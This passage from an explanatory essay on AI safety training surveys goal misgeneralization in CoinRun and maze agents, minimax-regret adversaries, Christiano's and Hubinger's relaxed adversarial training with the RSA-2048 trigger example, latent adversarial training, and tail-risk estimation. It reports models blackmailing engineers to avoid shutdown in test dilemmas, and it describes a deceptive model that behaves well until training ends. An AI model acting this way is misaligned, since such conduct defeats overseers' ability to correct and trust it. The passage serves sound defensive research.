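CoinRun offers some support for the third premise. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

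An agent can keep pursuing a proxy goal after training if few training situations penalise doing so. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* for scores between 0 and 1. If the proxy does badly in only 1% of training levels, pursuing it lowers the average score by at most 0.01. Training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore leave the agent still pursuing the proxy.

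Their remedy is to reward the adversary for regret, as MAESTRO does. Here the adversary chooses only the level, and regret is how far the agent's score falls below the best possible score under the intended goal. The agent is trained to minimize its highest regret across levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so a policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, including any that it meets after training.

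An adversary that only tries to lower the agent's score can miss the problem, because it may wall off the cheese, which teaches the agent nothing. An adversary rewarded for regret instead moves the cheese to a place the agent can reach but neglects.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods on three maze tasks. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mixture, agents kept pursuing the proxy goal until it failed in about 10% of training levels for two tasks and about 1% for the third. The best regret-based method stored levels with high regret and made small changes to them. When given exact regret values, this method kept agents from pursuing the proxy goal in all three tasks, even when the proxy failed in only one level in 100,000.

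The researchers had exact values for these mazes because they could solve them with an algorithm. When the same method had to estimate regret from the best score achieved so far, it did worse than random sampling on a task with keys and chests. The agent rarely reached a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated their regret.

The method also needs agents to be able to train in unusual levels, with a reward that remains correct there. If the reward ignored the trampled animals, the regret would be zero too.

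Results from language models give another reason to doubt the third premise, since training on a failure may correct only that kind of failure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test of fictional dilemmas in which models had, for example, blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training directly on similar cases improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after each had read different documents about how it should behave. The models adopted different values, so the same corrections can teach different goals.

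### Rewarding the adversary for unacceptable behaviour

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more direct change in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019). The adversary looks for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, whether or not the model does its task well. Christiano requires the standard for acceptable behaviour to be strict enough that a model that always meets it and does well on average should be good enough, but not so strict that meeting it makes the task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, so KataGo's lost rings would not count as unacceptable, but trampling the animals could.

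Some dangerous inputs are impossible to create during training. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. An adversary can't produce those factors, but someone may publish them after the model's release. Christiano therefore lets the adversary describe the input instead, for example as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls such a description a pseudo-input.

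Evan Hubinger developed this idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, also in 2019. In simplified form, training repeats three steps:

1. The adversary describes a situation α in which the model might behave unacceptably.
2. An overseer, such as a person who can consult the model, estimates how likely the situation is in real use and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it.
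3. Training penalises the model by the product of the two probabilities, and the adversary tries to make this product as large as possible.

The penalty approximates the overall risk:

P(unacceptable) ≈ max<sub>α</sub> P(α) · P(unacceptable | α)

If the factors of RSA-2048 have a 0.1% chance of appearing and the model would then misbehave 90% of the time, multiplying the two gives a 0.09% chance that both happen. This figure covers only the situation described, so a single narrow description underestimates the total risk if there are several separate dangers. A description broad enough to cover them all gives the right figure, but leaves most of the analysis to the overseer.

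Hubinger also considers a model that misbehaves at random. Suppose it behaves acceptably m times in training, and that before training every rate of misbehaviour seemed equally likely. If real use is exactly like training, the probability of at least one unacceptable action in the next n is

n / (m + n + 1)

After a million acceptable actions, the chance of at least one unacceptable action is about 1% in the next 10,000 and 50% in the next million. The calculation fails for a deceptive model that can tell when training has ended, because its good behaviour in training is little evidence of what it will do later.

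### Recognising what is unacceptable

For these proposals to work, somebody has to specify unacceptable behaviour and recognise it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* chose a relatively easy target, passages of text in which someone gets injured. People, some using a software tool, looked for such passages that a filter missed, and the researchers used them to improve the filter. Attackers like GPT-Red likewise earn rewards for violations their developers have specified, such as leaking private data.

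For a pseudo-input, the overseer has no output to inspect, so it must predict the model's behaviour from what it knows about the model. Hubinger therefore regards transparency, the ability to understand a model from the inside, as the core problem, and thinks the approach is unlikely to succeed without it. A neural network used as overseer may also have blind spots. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that such vulnerability to attack is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals.

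Researchers have tested a related idea, latent adversarial training, on language models. As *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains, the adversary changes the numbers inside the network instead of its input:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>δ</sub> loss(g<sub>θ</sub>(f<sub>θ</sub>(x) + δ), y)

Here f<sub>θ</sub> is the first part of the network, g<sub>θ</sub> is the rest, x is the input and y is the desired response. The adversary picks a small internal change δ that makes the response as bad as possible, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to resist it. This can expose a failure without needing an input that triggers it, though some of these changes may never occur in real use.

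*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) criticises earlier versions for usually steering the model towards a single harmful response, which covers only a narrow range of behaviour. Its method searches for several internal changes at once and favours sets that alter the model's behaviour in different ways. This variety should help against unknown harmful responses, but a model could resist them without having the intended goal.

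The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* tries to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an example of it. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each active independently on 1% of inputs. The estimated probability is then 0.01<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>, far too small to measure by sampling. In the paper's experiments, the approach had not yet outperformed existing sampling methods. It also assumes a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe but that a useful model would almost never trigger. The Center states that it does not know how to build such a detector.
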